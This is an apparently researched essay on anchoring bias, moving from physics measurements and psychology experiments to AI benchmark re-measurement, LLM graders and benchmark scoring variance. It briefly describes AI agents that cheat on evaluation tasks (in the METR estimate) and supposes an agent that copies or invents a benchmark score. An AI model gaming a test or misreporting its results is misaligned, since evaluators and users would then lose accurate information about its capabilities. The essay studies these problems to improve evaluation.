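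A group in Irvine, California, tested the law of gravity in 1985 while knowing one of its test masses only to within 1%. The group was aiming for a precision of one part in 10,000, and someone outside the group kept the exact figure for the mass. After unblinding, the group improved its analysis and published the improvements along with the original blind result.

### Experiments on people

The best-known experiment on anchoring is in Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 in front of each participant. They then asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among people who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

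Psychologists express the strength of such an effect as an anchoring index:

(difference between the two groups' answers) / (difference between the two anchors)

For the wheel, this is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 36%. It would be 0% if people ignored the number and 100% if they copied it.

Anchoring has held up well in replications, unlike some other famous findings in psychology. In 2014 the Many Labs project put four anchoring questions to 36 groups of participants, more than 6,000 people. For one question, people estimated the distance from San Francisco to New York after being told either that it was more than 1,500 miles or that it was less than 6,000 miles. The effects were larger than in the original study.

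Experts are also susceptible to anchoring. In 1987 Northcraft and Neale had estate agents visit a house and estimate its value, using an information packet in which the asking price varied between agents. Kahneman later put the anchoring index at 41% for the agents and 48% for business students with no experience of selling houses. The agents mostly denied that the asking price had influenced them.

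An asking price, like a published measurement and unlike a number on a wheel, carries some information about the value being estimated. Giving it some weight is reasonable, so some of the 41% may not be a mistake. But neither experiment involved measuring anything with an instrument. An estate agent can choose a figure closer to the asking price, whereas a physicist's result can move towards a published value only through choices about data and corrections. The index is therefore a poor guide to how far a physicist's result would move.

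Errors in recording data are a closer comparison. In 1978 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal reviewed 21 studies, covering roughly 140,000 observations by more than 300 observers, in which people wrote down responses that a machine also recorded. Jeng reports that about two-thirds of the recording errors favoured the observer's hypothesis; without bias, about half would be expected to. This is unusually good evidence of expectation bias because the errors could be checked against the machine's record. The effect on a study's final result, however, depends on how many errors there were.

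How far an anchor can move a result also depends on how much the analysis leaves to judgment. *Many hands make tight work* (Silberzahn and Uhlmann, 2015) describes an experiment in which 29 research teams used the same data to test whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Each team chose its own method. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link, and in the median result, darker-skinned players were 1.3 times as likely to get a red card. Individual results ranged from a slight tendency in the opposite direction to a very strong link. After the first round, the organisers showed the teams each other's methods but not the results.

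All of these teams had the same data, so differences in apparatus can't explain the spread. With so many defensible methods, a team that knew an earlier answer could probably have found a method that reproduced it. The experiment did not test whether teams would do this, because it had no group that saw an earlier answer before starting.

### AI graders that know whose answer they are marking

Clean experiments are much easier to run on a language model that grades benchmark answers than on a physicist. An evaluator can hide a fact from the model by leaving it out of the prompt. The evaluator can also have the model grade the same answer twice, once with the fact and once without it, in separate sessions so that the second carries no memory of the first.

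Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, used this design to test whether showing the name of the model that wrote an answer changes its grade. Three models answered 58 questions, half of them factual and half about politics or preferences. Seven models then graded the stored answers, both with the author's name hidden and with it shown. No model graded its own answers, which left 18 pairs of grader and author. Pardasani and Singh concluded that names made little difference on factual questions and more on politically sensitive ones. For example, they reported that on questions about the international contest over computer chips, the model GLM 5.1 graded another model's answers 7 points higher when the name was shown (p = 0.025).

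The results are much weaker than that example suggests. The main tables compare each of the 18 pairs on the factual questions and on the others, which makes 36 comparisons. Three have a p-value below 0.05. If names had no effect, one would expect about two, and three or more would turn up roughly a quarter of the time. None of the three would pass the usual correction for 36 comparisons, which requires a p-value below about 0.0014. The differences also have no common direction, since 19 of the 35 with a legible figure are positive and 16 are negative.

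The chip result comes from a small subset of the questions, and the more ways researchers divide their data, the more likely they are to find a low p-value somewhere. There is also some doubt about the result's direction, because the paper's formula subtracts the score with the name from the anonymous score. A positive difference should therefore mean that the name lowered the grade, but the text treats it as an increase.

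The study is also too small to show that names don't matter. When GPT OSS graded DeepSeek's answers to the political and preference questions, the difference had a standard error of about 1.4 points. That comparison would usually have failed to detect a real effect of 2 points. Some of the other comparisons used only six or eight questions. Pardasani and Singh call the work a pilot and recommend larger samples.

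A larger version would still test expectation bias, which differs slightly from anchoring on an earlier score. A famous name may lead a grader to expect a good answer, but it does not give the grader a number to move toward.

Telling the grader what somebody else thought of the answer comes closer. Pardasani and Singh cite earlier experiments in which graders gave higher scores to answers with a label such as "refined", or with a statement that most people preferred them, even though the answers were no better. A numerical version could use the anchoring index. In a randomly chosen half of the sessions, an evaluator would tell the grader that another grader had given the answer 4 out of 10, and in the other half that it had given 8. If the average grades differed by 1 point, the index would be 25%. The evaluator would have to make up the earlier grades, because real ones tend to be higher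 for better answers, so a grader that ignored them would still seem to follow them.

Even a strongly anchored grader might not change a benchmark score much. On many benchmarks, the grader only marks answers right or wrong, and a small shift in judgment changes the mark only for borderline answers.

Pardasani and Singh also propose a way to prove that a grader worked blind. The grader combines its score with a secret random string, computes a short code from them and publishes the code. The grader is given the model's name only after publishing the code. When it later reveals the score and the string, anyone can recompute the code and check that the score has not changed. This guards well against altering a grade afterwards, but it doesn't prove that the grading was blind, because someone could have told the grader the name privately or the grader could have recognised the model's style.

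### AI agents that rerun a benchmark

A grader that marks one answer at a time doesn't see the total score and can't decide when the evaluation ends. An AI agent that reruns a whole benchmark may be able to do both. If it is told to reproduce a published score, it may get 74%, read that the developer got 80%, look for faults in its setup, and stop once it reaches 79%. Its instructions would then lead it to apply the same stopping rule, ending the search for errors when its score is close to the published one.

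To detect anchoring, an evaluator could give many copies of an agent the same model, benchmark and tools, and block internet access so that the copies can't look up the real score. Half would be told that the published score is 70%, and half that it is 80%. An anchoring index of 20% would put the two groups' average reported scores 2 points apart. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 2 points, about 17 copies per group would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. A third group, given no published score, would provide a baseline.

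The evaluator should also keep a log of every run, which would show whether an agent that reports 80% obtained that score. If it didn't, it copied or invented the result, which is a different fault from anchoring. The log would also show how many setups each agent tried and whether it stopped once it got close to the number it had read, a check that physicists' notebooks rarely allow.

The wording of the task would strongly affect what the experiment measures. If an agent is told to match the published score, a difference between the groups would partly reflect the agent following that instruction. A fairer test of anchoring would be to ask the agent for the most accurate score possible and mention the published one only as background. Comparing results from the two wordings would show how much of the effect comes from the instruction and how much from seeing the number.

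## A model of anchoring and its predictions for benchmark scores

Until someone runs such an experiment, the evidence about benchmarks has to come from published scores and evaluators' records. A simple model of the stopping rule helps us decide what to look for in them.

### The stopping rule in numbers

Suppose several laboratories measure a quantity whose true value is 0. Before any extra checking, their results follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The first laboratory publishes 2. The second publishes its first result if it is between 1 and 3. Otherwise, it looks for faults, changes something and measures again until it gets a result in that range. Each later laboratory does the same, accepting only a result within 1 of the value published just before. The numbers are invented for illustration.

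The second laboratory's published result always comes from the slice of the bell curve between 1 and 3. The average of such a slice is

mean = σ × [φ(a) − φ(b)] / [Φ(b) − Φ(a)]

Here σ is the standard deviation, a and b are the ends of the slice in standard deviations from the true value, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. With σ = 2, a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, this gives

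mean = 2 × (0.3521 − 0.1295) / (0.9332 − 0.6915) = 1.84

The expected value moves slightly toward the truth because the curve is higher at 1 than at 3, which makes results near 1 more common. Results within the slice have a standard deviation of about 0.55, compared with 2 for unchecked results. Repeating the calculation around 1.84 gives 1.69, and repeating it around 1.69 gives 1.56. (Each laboratory's real target is whatever its predecessor published, not the predecessor's expected value, but this shortcut changes the figures by less than 0.01.)

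Each expected error is about 92% of the one before it, so the error takes eight or nine laboratories to halve. A stricter tolerance makes this much slower. When the largest acceptable gap, w, is small compared with σ, each laboratory removes roughly w²/(3σ²) of the error. Reducing w from 1 to 0.5 cuts the correction from 8% to 2% per laboratory, and the error then takes more than 30 laboratories to halve.

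Each attempt has a 24% chance of landing between 1 and 3, so the second laboratory needs about four attempts on average. The published results then agree far too closely. Two independent results would typically differ by about 2.8, but each laboratory's result here is within 1 of its predecessor's. If every laboratory correctly stated its uncertainty as 2, the z that *Not Normal* uses to compare pairs would never exceed 0.35 for neighbouring results, whereas half of the values should be above 0.67 for independent ones.

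The anchored results are individually no worse than unchecked ones. A laboratory that published its first attempt would typically be off by 2, while the three anchored laboratories are typically off by 1.8 or 1.9. The problem arises when somebody averages the results. Three independent results have an expected average of 0, but these three have an expected average of about 1.7, and a reader would take their close agreement as a reason to trust that average.

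On a benchmark, evaluators are more likely to compare their scores with the developer's report than with the latest re-measurement. If we add 80 to every value in the example, the model's long-run score is 80% and the developer has reported 82%. If evaluators keep adjusting their setup until they are within a point of the reported score, the expected re-measurement is 81.84% for the tenth evaluator as well as the first. Because the target is fixed, re-measurements stay level on average instead of creeping slowly. The physicists who measured the speed of light in the late 1930s also had a fixed target, Birge's recommended value, so this version of the model fits their flat results better.

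A much more precise method can end the plateau. Suppose a new instrument gives results with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of only 0.2, and the last published value was 1.56. To get within 1 of that value, the laboratory needs a result above 0.56, which happens about once in 400 attempts. The laboratory will run out of faults to look for long before then, and will have to either give up or publish the disagreement, which would make the accepted value jump.

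The model treats every recheck as a fresh draw from the same distribution. This is unfair to the laboratories, because real checks remove faults, so later attempts should be better than earlier ones. A laboratory that removed enough faults would end up near 0 and could no longer match its predecessor. The model fits best when the remaining error comes from choices with no clear right answer, or from faults that nobody has thought of.

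### Averaging with earlier results

Anchoring doesn't have to involve repeated attempts. A researcher could measure once and report a compromise between the new result and the old ones. Knyazev and Oosterhuis (2022), in *The Bandwagon Effect*, analysed a model of this kind for online ratings, where people see the average rating before they give their own. The probability that the next person gives a positive rating is

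λ × p + (1 − λ) × (average of the earlier ratings)

where p is the share of people who would like the item if they knew nobody else's opinion, and λ is the weight that the person gives to their own. In the model, λ can shrink as more ratings accumulate, because people tend to follow a large crowd more than a small one.

Knyazev and Oosterhuis proved that the ratings and their running average are unbiased. If the same process were repeated many times, the runs where early ratings were too high would balance those where they were too low. In any single run, though, an early error shifts later ratings in the same direction.

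If the first measurement is 2, the true value is 0 and λ is one half, the model gives the next three measurements expected values of 1, 0.75 and about 0.63. After 100 measurements, the expected average is still 0.23 too high, compared with 0.02 if the later measurements had been independent.

The simulations in *The Bandwagon Effect* show how slow the correction can be. The true share of positive ratings was 40%. When people ignored each other, fewer than 300 ratings reliably brought the average within five percentage points of it. With a weak bandwagon effect it took more than 1,000, and with a strong one even a million were not enough. The average settles on the true value only if the sum of the squares of λ grows without limit. The sum stays finite if, for example, the nth person gives their own opinion a weight of 1/n.

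On average, the stopping rule gives results similar to a weighted average with 8% of the weight on a new measurement and 92% on the previous result. But a researcher who averages makes only one attempt, and a large disagreement becomes a smaller one that readers can still see. A researcher who follows the stopping rule makes several attempts and publishes no disagreement larger than the tolerance. Tolerances probably vary among real evaluators, which would make that cut-off less sharp.

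The lack of bias also depends on early errors balancing out, which may not happen with benchmarks. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested many different prompts on embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare passages. For most models, the reported score was above the median from these runs. If first reports are usually a little high, later results that partly average them in will usually be a little high too.

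### Selection by publication

Publication selection can bias the average published result even without repeated attempts or compromise. *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference* (Scargle, 1999) describes this selection with a function S(Z), the probability that a study with result Z gets published. The average published result is then the average of all results, each weighted by S(Z). In Scargle's example, 1,000 studies look for an effect that doesn't exist, and only those with a Z of at least 1.645 get published. That leaves 50 studies with an average Z of 2.06, which together look like overwhelming evidence for the effect.

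For selection by agreement, let S be 1 for results within 1 of the earlier value and 0 for all others. If the earlier value is 2, the published results come from the same slice of the bell curve as before, with the same mean of 1.84 and standard deviation of 0.55. So readers can't tell this kind of selection from the stopping rule by looking at the published numbers. Under selection, about three studies go unpublished for every one published, whereas under the stopping rule a single laboratory discards about three attempts before it publishes. Scargle regards the real selection function as unknowable, because it depends on many human decisions, from whether an author submits a paper to whether a reviewer of the literature finds it.

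Selection can also happen inside one experiment. Jeng reports that Millikan threw out a few oil drops because their charges were too far from the value he believed in. Jeng also mentions a suggestion that Gregor Mendel, whose results on inheritance in peas were closer to theory than chance would normally allow, may have kept a running count and stopped when the ratio was what he expected. An evaluator could similarly rerun a benchmark with the same settings and stop when the score was what they expected.

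### What anchoring needs

The stopping rule works as it does in the model only if laboratories measure a fixed quantity, know an earlier value, have some freedom in how they measure, are rewarded for agreeing, and stop because repeating the measurement takes too much time or money. The table shows how far these five conditions hold for four kinds of AI result. A rerun baseline is an existing model that researchers test again to compare it with their own. A capability estimate is a figure calculated from scores, such as the length of task a model can complete half the time.

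| Condition | Developer's first report | Outside re-measurement | Rerun baseline | Capability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quantity | Yes, for a given procedure | Mostly | Mostly | Often not |
| Known earlier value | No | Usually | Usually | Sometimes |
| Freedom in the procedure | Yes | Yes | Yes | A great deal |
| Reward for agreement | Little | Some | Mixed | Varies |
| Costly repetition | Less than for others | Yes, for long tasks | Yes | Yes |

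*Position* (2026), a paper on how long evaluation results stay valid, disputes that benchmark scores are fixed quantities, partly because benchmark questions leak into training data. It cites an estimate that this leakage makes a static test useless within six to twelve months. Leakage is a serious problem for anyone comparing an old model with a new one, but it matters less here, because if two evaluators test the same unchanged model, any leaked questions affect both scores. The quantity can also drift in other ways. A company may alter a model that it serves online, and Epoch AI notes that agents with web access sometimes find the original dataset, which becomes easier as more sites copy it. A capability estimate for one model may be stable enough, but there is no reason to expect an estimate of how fast AI is improving to stay the same from year to year.

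A developer's first report can't be anchored on an earlier score for the same model, because there isn't one. Rivals' scores or an internal target may influence the report, but mainly by creating pressure to score high. Outside evaluators can anchor on the developer's score, which the developer usually announces when it releases the model.

Evaluators' choices can change a score considerably even when the tasks are the same. MiniMax, an AI developer, reported that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one. Scores also vary by chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each without changing anything, and each agent's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One agent averaged 63.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.1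 points. If its published score had been 65%, an evaluator could have got within half a point of that by running it about seven times and keeping the run that matched.

The reward for agreement is clearest for people who write evaluation code. Inspect Evals' *Benchmark Implementation Methodology*, a guide for contributors to a public collection of benchmarks, asks for at least one set of published results to validate against. It tells contributors to include a table comparing their scores with the originals, and to document discrepancies and how they resolved them. This is a reasonable way to catch bugs, and the guide also recommends checks that don't depend on the outcome, such as marking a few answers by hand. But a contributor whose scores match has less to explain. An outside evaluator, by contrast, may gain from disagreeing, because showing that a company's score is too high attracts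 attention.

Researchers who rerun a baseline have mixed incentives. Reviewers may object if the score is far from the published one, but a low baseline makes the new method look better. Researchers are therefore likely to search harder for faults when the baseline scores too low for reviewers to accept, or high enough to threaten their own result. Many avoid the problem by copying the published score instead of measuring it. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that 22 took at least some comparison scores from other reports, and only eight reran the comparison models under a common setup.

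The stopping rule can produce anchoring only if runs are cheap enough for an evaluator to make several, but expensive enough that the evaluator wants to stop and few other people try. GPQA-Diamond is cheap to run, and Epoch AI says that evaluators typically run such benchmarks 8 to 32 times and average the results. If they publish every run, they have little opportunity to select a preferred score. Agent benchmarks are more expensive, and Bjarnason and colleagues say that most researchers run each task only once. An evaluator who can barely afford one full run can't keep trying until the score matches an earlier one. The earlier score would then be more likely to influence the published record because evaluators average it with their own result or decide not to publish.

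Outside evaluators' re-measurements of open models on moderately expensive benchmarks come closest to meeting all five conditions. The evaluator knows the developer's score and often uses it to check that a provider is serving the model properly.

### Three predictions

If anchoring affects these re-measurements, they should cluster around the first published score more closely than expected from their measurement errors. Clustering can have other causes, such as shared code, so a stronger test would compare evaluators who finished before the developer published a score with those who finished afterwards. Anchoring predicts that the second group's scores will be closer to the developer's, while shared code predicts that both groups will be equally close. Anchoring also predicts that if a developer corrects a score from 82% to 79% because of a reporting error, without changing the model, later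 re-measurements will fall too.

Under this model, a first result that disagrees with the published value also leads to more debugging than one that agrees. In the numerical example, a laboratory whose first result is within the tolerance stops there, while one whose first result is outside it makes about four more attempts on average. To test this on benchmarks, one could use an evaluator's run logs to compare the first complete score for each model with the published one and count the changes to the setup before the evaluator reported a result. Averaging and publication selection need not produce this pattern, so it is the most specific sign of the stopping rule.

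Finally, errors should persist until somebody uses a different method. This prediction is easy to confirm, but such persistence is weak evidence of anchoring. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes errors in HAL, a public leaderboard for AI agents, and elsewhere. In one case, a 13-point gap between two scaffolds closed when every run was graded; in another, regrading changed a score from 0.99 to 0.17. The paper points out that rerunning released code reproduces its errors. Someone who had never seen the old scores would get the same wrong answers, just as anyone who used Millikan's viscosity value would have got a low electron charge. To count as evidence of anchoring, an error would have to survive a change of code and disappear when the evaluator doesn't know the earlier score.

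### Reruns share the same tasks

A test of the clustering prediction can easily go wrong because the usual standard error includes variation from the choice of benchmark tasks. Evaluators who use the same tasks share that error, so it cancels out of the differences between their scores.

For the ten runs of the agent that averaged 63.5% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for example, the usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.635 × 0.365 / 500), or about 2.2 points. The actual standard deviation was half that, and all ten scores were between 61.8% and 65.0%. Ten independent measurements with errors of 2.2 points would agree this closely only about 2% of the time. This agreement isn't evidence of anchoring, because a computer produced all ten scores under identical settings, with no target to match.

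The trap is worse with more consistent models. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the same 50 computer-use tasks five times. It fully completed 42 of them every time, six of them never, and the other two in four of the five runs. It therefore completed between 84% and 88% of the tasks in every run, whereas the usual 95% interval would be roughly 78% to 96%.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the run-to-run part of a score's variation prediction noise. This is the right yardstick for a test of anchoring. If pᵢ is the model's success rate on task i, and there are n tasks, the standard deviation from run to run is

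√( Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ) / n

A task that the model always solves or always fails adds nothing to the sum. For GPT-6 Astra, the two varying tasks each had a success rate of 80%, so the formula gives √0.32 / 50, or about 1.1 points. The usual formula gives 4.7. Wang adds that such question-by-question data gives a much better estimate of prediction noise than the spread of a few overall scores.

The expected gap between two evaluators' scores also depends on how many runs each averaged. Two evaluators who each ran the 63.5% agent once should differ by about 1.6 points (1.1 × √2). If each averaged 16 runs, they should differ by only about 0.4. Repeated gaps of half a point would therefore be suspiciously small between single runs but ordinary between such averages. Epoch AI closely matched published scores in eight GPQA-Diamond comparisons, but judging whether those matches are suspiciously close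 would require the developers' run counts and question-level results.

Scores from setups with different prompts, providers and scaffolds should vary more than scores from identical reruns. If scores from several different setups agreed more closely than reruns do, that would be hard to explain unless the earlier score had influenced the evaluators or which results they published. But wider scatter wouldn't rule out anchoring. As with Youden's disagreeing laboratories, the results might have differed even more if nobody had known the first one.

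### The nearest existing tests

No published study seems to have tested directly whether knowing a model's published score changes the score that evaluators report.

*There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* (2025) is the closest test of the debugging prediction. It found that people doing statistical programming were significantly more likely to detect a coding error when it produced an unexpected result. This is good evidence for selective error-checking, because the experiment controlled whether the error led to a surprising answer. However, it tested expectations in general, not expectations set by someone else's published score. The paper also conjectures that people may be slower to notice errors that produce favourable results. It suggests that, because debugging takes effort, requiring researchers to release their code could make them check it more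 carefully. That might help with benchmarks too, but only if evaluators expect others to read the code and not just run it.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested language models that grade answers. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades when the prompt included information about an earlier score, and the largest average drop was about 0.7 points. The design didn't isolate the effect of the number, so part of the change may have come from presenting the task as a revision of earlier work. The experiment also covered only single grades, so it can't show whether an evaluator would keep adjusting a whole benchmark run until the total looked right.

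In at least one clear case, an evaluator published a score that disagreed with an earlier one instead of changing the prompt until the two matched. Anthropic reported that the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024 scored 65% on GPQA-Diamond. Epoch AI ran the model on the benchmark 16 times, got 55% ± 3, and published that figure. It attributed the gap to different settings but couldn't identify which ones, because those who report scores often don't disclose their prompt and temperature. This one case doesn't show how often evaluators keep adjusting their settings until they match a known score.

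## Repeated scoring of the same AI model

Epoch AI's and Anthropic's scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet look far apart, but we can't interpret the gap without knowing how much scores usually differ. To look for anchoring, we need a rough estimate of how much two scores would differ if the second evaluator had never seen the first.

### One set of answers, several scores

Scores can start to differ after the model has finished answering. Masters and colleagues audited 50 popular code repositories for testing or training models and found that none reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs next to the main score. Some programs count a crashed run as a wrong answer, while others leave it out. If a model solves 300 of 500 tasks and 50 of the other runs crash, it scores 60% when crashes count as wrong answers and 67% (300/450) when they are left out.

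The audit also lists 37 discrepancies between reporting conventions: 22 about success on tasks, nine about costs or token counts, and six about timing. By the audit's own classification, only five of the 37 involve the same output or record, and four of those are about costs or tokens, so most of the discrepancies are not cases of identical answers getting different marks.

The fifth is doubtful because it compares two different sets of solutions to SWE-bench Verified, both from GPT-4o but with different scaffolds. Their scores were 15.6 points apart. One scaffold produced no solution for 50 of the 500 problems, and the other for four. Leaving out the missing solutions reduces the gap to 13.3 points, so the reporting rule explains 2.3 points of it.

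Masters and colleagues also ran an experiment that isolates the reporting rule much better. They took stored outputs from several benchmarks and changed only the method for turning those outputs into a score.

| Benchmark | Task | What changed | Largest change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | Code that runs and marks the answers | 0.6 |
| GPQA | Multiple-choice science | How the answer is extracted | 1.0 |
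| BrowseComp | Finding facts on the web | Which of four graders marks the answers | 4.2 |
| Tau-bench | Customer service | Checking the final database or the agent's actions | 16.9 |
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning contests | What counts as a pass | 20.9 |

The stored contest entries pass 34.2% of the time if a pass means beating the median human entry, and 13.3% of the time if it means winning a gold medal. The 20.9-point difference is less alarming than it sounds, because the two rates measure different things and there is no reason to expect them to match.

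The tau-bench result is more worrying because both rules are meant to measure whether the agent completed its task. One rule checks the final state of the company's database, and the other compares the agent's actions with a reference list. An agent that reaches the right result through actions that differ from the list can pass the first check and fail the second. Switching rules reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

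Capability estimates can be even more sensitive to how runs are scored. According to LayerLens' *The Score on the Box*, the evaluation group METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could handle tasks of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

Scoring stored outputs again costs very little, so an evaluator who can afford only one run of an agent benchmark can still try several reporting rules on it. Each rule gives the evaluator another chance to match a known score.

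### LLaMA-65B on MMLU

The best-known case in the audit concerns LLaMA-65B, a language model from Meta, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In 2023, users noticed that the model's MMLU score was much lower on the Open LLM Leaderboard than in Meta's paper. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports an investigation by Hugging Face, the company that ran the leaderboard. Hugging Face tested the same models with the original code from Berkeley, Stanford's HELM, and the harness the leaderboard used, which came from the research group EleutherAI.

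| Model | Berkeley code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

The questions and answer options were identical, but the text around them differed slightly. For example, the EleutherAI harness left out the line naming the subject and put the word "Choices" before the options.

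The three programs also got the model's answer in different ways. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. The Berkeley code compared only the probabilities of A, B, C and D and took the highest. HELM required the model to produce the letter, so the model got no credit if its most probable next token was some other word. The EleutherAI harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, each consisting of a letter and the text after it.

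Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose the right answer is B, and the model gives the letter B a probability of 0.5 and A a probability of 0.3. The Berkeley code picks B. Now suppose that the text of answer A is three tokens long, the text of B is eight, and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.7. The complete answers then have probabilities of

A: 0.3 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.10

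B: 0.5 × 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.03

so the EleutherAI harness picks A. The longer answer loses because it contains more uncertain tokens. Evaluators can correct for this by dividing the logarithm of each probability by the number of tokens, which in this example makes B the winner again.

Hugging Face didn't vary the prompt and the extraction method separately, so we can't tell from its figures how much each contributed. The EleutherAI harness wasn't simply stricter, since GPT-NeoX-20B and Falcon-7B scored seven to ten points higher with it than with the Berkeley code, where they did little better than guessing (25%). Falcon-40B also scored higher than LLaMA-65B with the harness, but lower with the other two programs. Falcon-40B's scores with the Berkeley code and the harness differed by only 3.1 points. Masters and colleagues cite the same Hugging Face post but list the difference as 10.5, which looks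 like a mistake.

### How the harness came to match

How people fixed the problem is at least as relevant to anchoring as the gap itself. In a discussion on the leaderboard's site, *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, one user who had got nearly the published score with HELM concluded that the leaderboard's number seemed wrong. The person who had implemented MMLU for Meta's paper then posted the prompt format. A contributor proposed a change to the harness and judged it by how close the new scores came to the paper's. With the change, LLaMA-13B matched the published 46.9%, while LLaMA-7B got 32.2% against a published 35.1%. In another thread, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user reported a tokenization fault in the leaderboard's version of the harness, which had lowered the scores of LLaMA-based models by about five points on average.

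This is a form of selective error-checking, since a low score for a well-known model is sure to attract complaints and the extra seven points for GPT-NeoX-20B were less likely to attract any.

But it's a poor example of a biased result. The searchers had the Berkeley code as well as a target number, so they could copy its procedure. The contributor also reported the LLaMA-7B score although it was still almost three points too low. Someone following Birge's stopping rule would have kept looking for errors. One participant who had worked on the harness doubted that the change should matter at all, and said that if it did, "that's a condemnation of our eval benchmarks".

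EleutherAI's harness then adopted a procedure similar to the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning the whole leaderboard with it. According to Hugging Face, the leaderboard evaluated over 11,000 models before the company archived it, although it used other benchmarks from June 2024. Anyone who used the new harness would get scores closer to those in Meta's paper, even without having read it. This makes it harder to separate anchoring from shared methods, because a comparison with one published score influenced the choice of the shared method.

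It did not settle how to run MMLU, either. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticized developers for still reporting scores from non-standard prompts, so it published its own results with every prompt and answer.

### Seeds, settings and hardware

Even with the same harness, scores can vary a great deal on small benchmarks. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small models 20 times each on sets of mathematics problems, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices between possible next tokens. One of the sets, AIME 2024, has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

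They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds, but the upper figure can't be right. If a model's answers to 30 problems are independent, the standard deviation of its score is at most √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. The 15 points is probably the difference between the highest and lowest scores. In the main results, the standard deviations on AIME 2024 are mostly between 3 and 8 points, which is still large.

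Other choices had effects of a similar size. Varying the temperature between 0 and 1 moved scores by up to 15 points, and varying top_p, a setting that excludes improbable tokens, moved them by up to 8 points. Models also scored lower when the evaluator limited the length of their answers or didn't use the prompt format they had been trained on.

The effect of hardware is less certain. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters, AIME 2024 scores varied by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another, after averaging over several seeds. If they used ten seeds per cluster, their usual number for this benchmark, chance alone would typically produce a range of 4 to 5 points across the clusters. So hardware may well have an effect, but it is probably smaller than the observed differences.

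The same caution applies to their comparison of two harnesses. One model scored 26.6% with both, while S1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. Each score was an average of only three runs. Given the run-to-run variation they found for S1.1-7B elsewhere, the 4.5-point gap is about 1.7 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

AIME 2024 is noisy enough that an evaluator could match almost any score near a model's average by rerunning the test. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points across runs. If someone had published a score of 33.3% for it (10 of 30 correct), about one run in six would give exactly that score with no change to the settings.

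Hochlehnert and colleagues reran a number of models under a standardized setup, and recent 1.5-billion-parameter models often scored well below their originally reported results. The OpenRS paper, for example, had reported gains of 10–15% on several benchmarks from extra training. In the rerun, the three OpenRS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, all well within the noise of the starting model's 28.7%.

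The evaluators knew the published scores and had some freedom to match them, since they chose the best temperature and top_p for each model. This should have raised the scores, yet many still came out low, which is decent evidence that knowing a score doesn't force evaluators to reproduce it. However, they were writing a paper about unreliable results, so disagreement was more useful to them than to someone who only wanted a working harness.

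### Developers' scores and outside runs

For most new models, the developer publishes the first score that anyone could anchor on. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* notes that Epoch AI and the testing firm Artificial Analysis run some benchmarks after a model's release, but that people usually cite other numbers. Developers' reports also rarely include outside results. *The novelty exposed* found third-party evaluations in only eight of 40 technical reports on open-weight models.

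All eight published GPQA-Diamond scores were close to Epoch AI's, but six of the seven that developers reported themselves were higher. On average, the seven were 1.1 points above Epoch AI's. If each score were equally likely to be above or below Epoch AI's, at least six of seven would be higher about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence that developers' scores tend to be slightly high. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation was rare, though it compared only the best available model from each developer, on a single benchmark.

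SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) made a much larger comparison and found a bigger difference. It used 194 pairs of scores, each with one from the developer and one from an outside evaluator. The developers' scores were higher by an average of 5.0 points, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 6.6. This gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers. In *About This Project*, Donahue (2026) describes the study as his work for a research fellowship on AI safety and governance.

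Individual gaps vary widely around the average. If the pairs are independent, the width of the interval for 194 pairs implies a standard deviation of about 11 points. In many pairs, therefore, the two scores must have been much less than 5 points apart, or the outside score must have been higher. SPAR's *How We Built This* gives the example of MiMo-V2-Flash, which scored 83.7% on GPQA-Diamond according to its developer and 83.5% according to Artificial Analysis. The page calls this 0.2-point gap typical of the average bias, which is wrong if the average is 5.0, though the gap may be typical of GPQA-Diamond.

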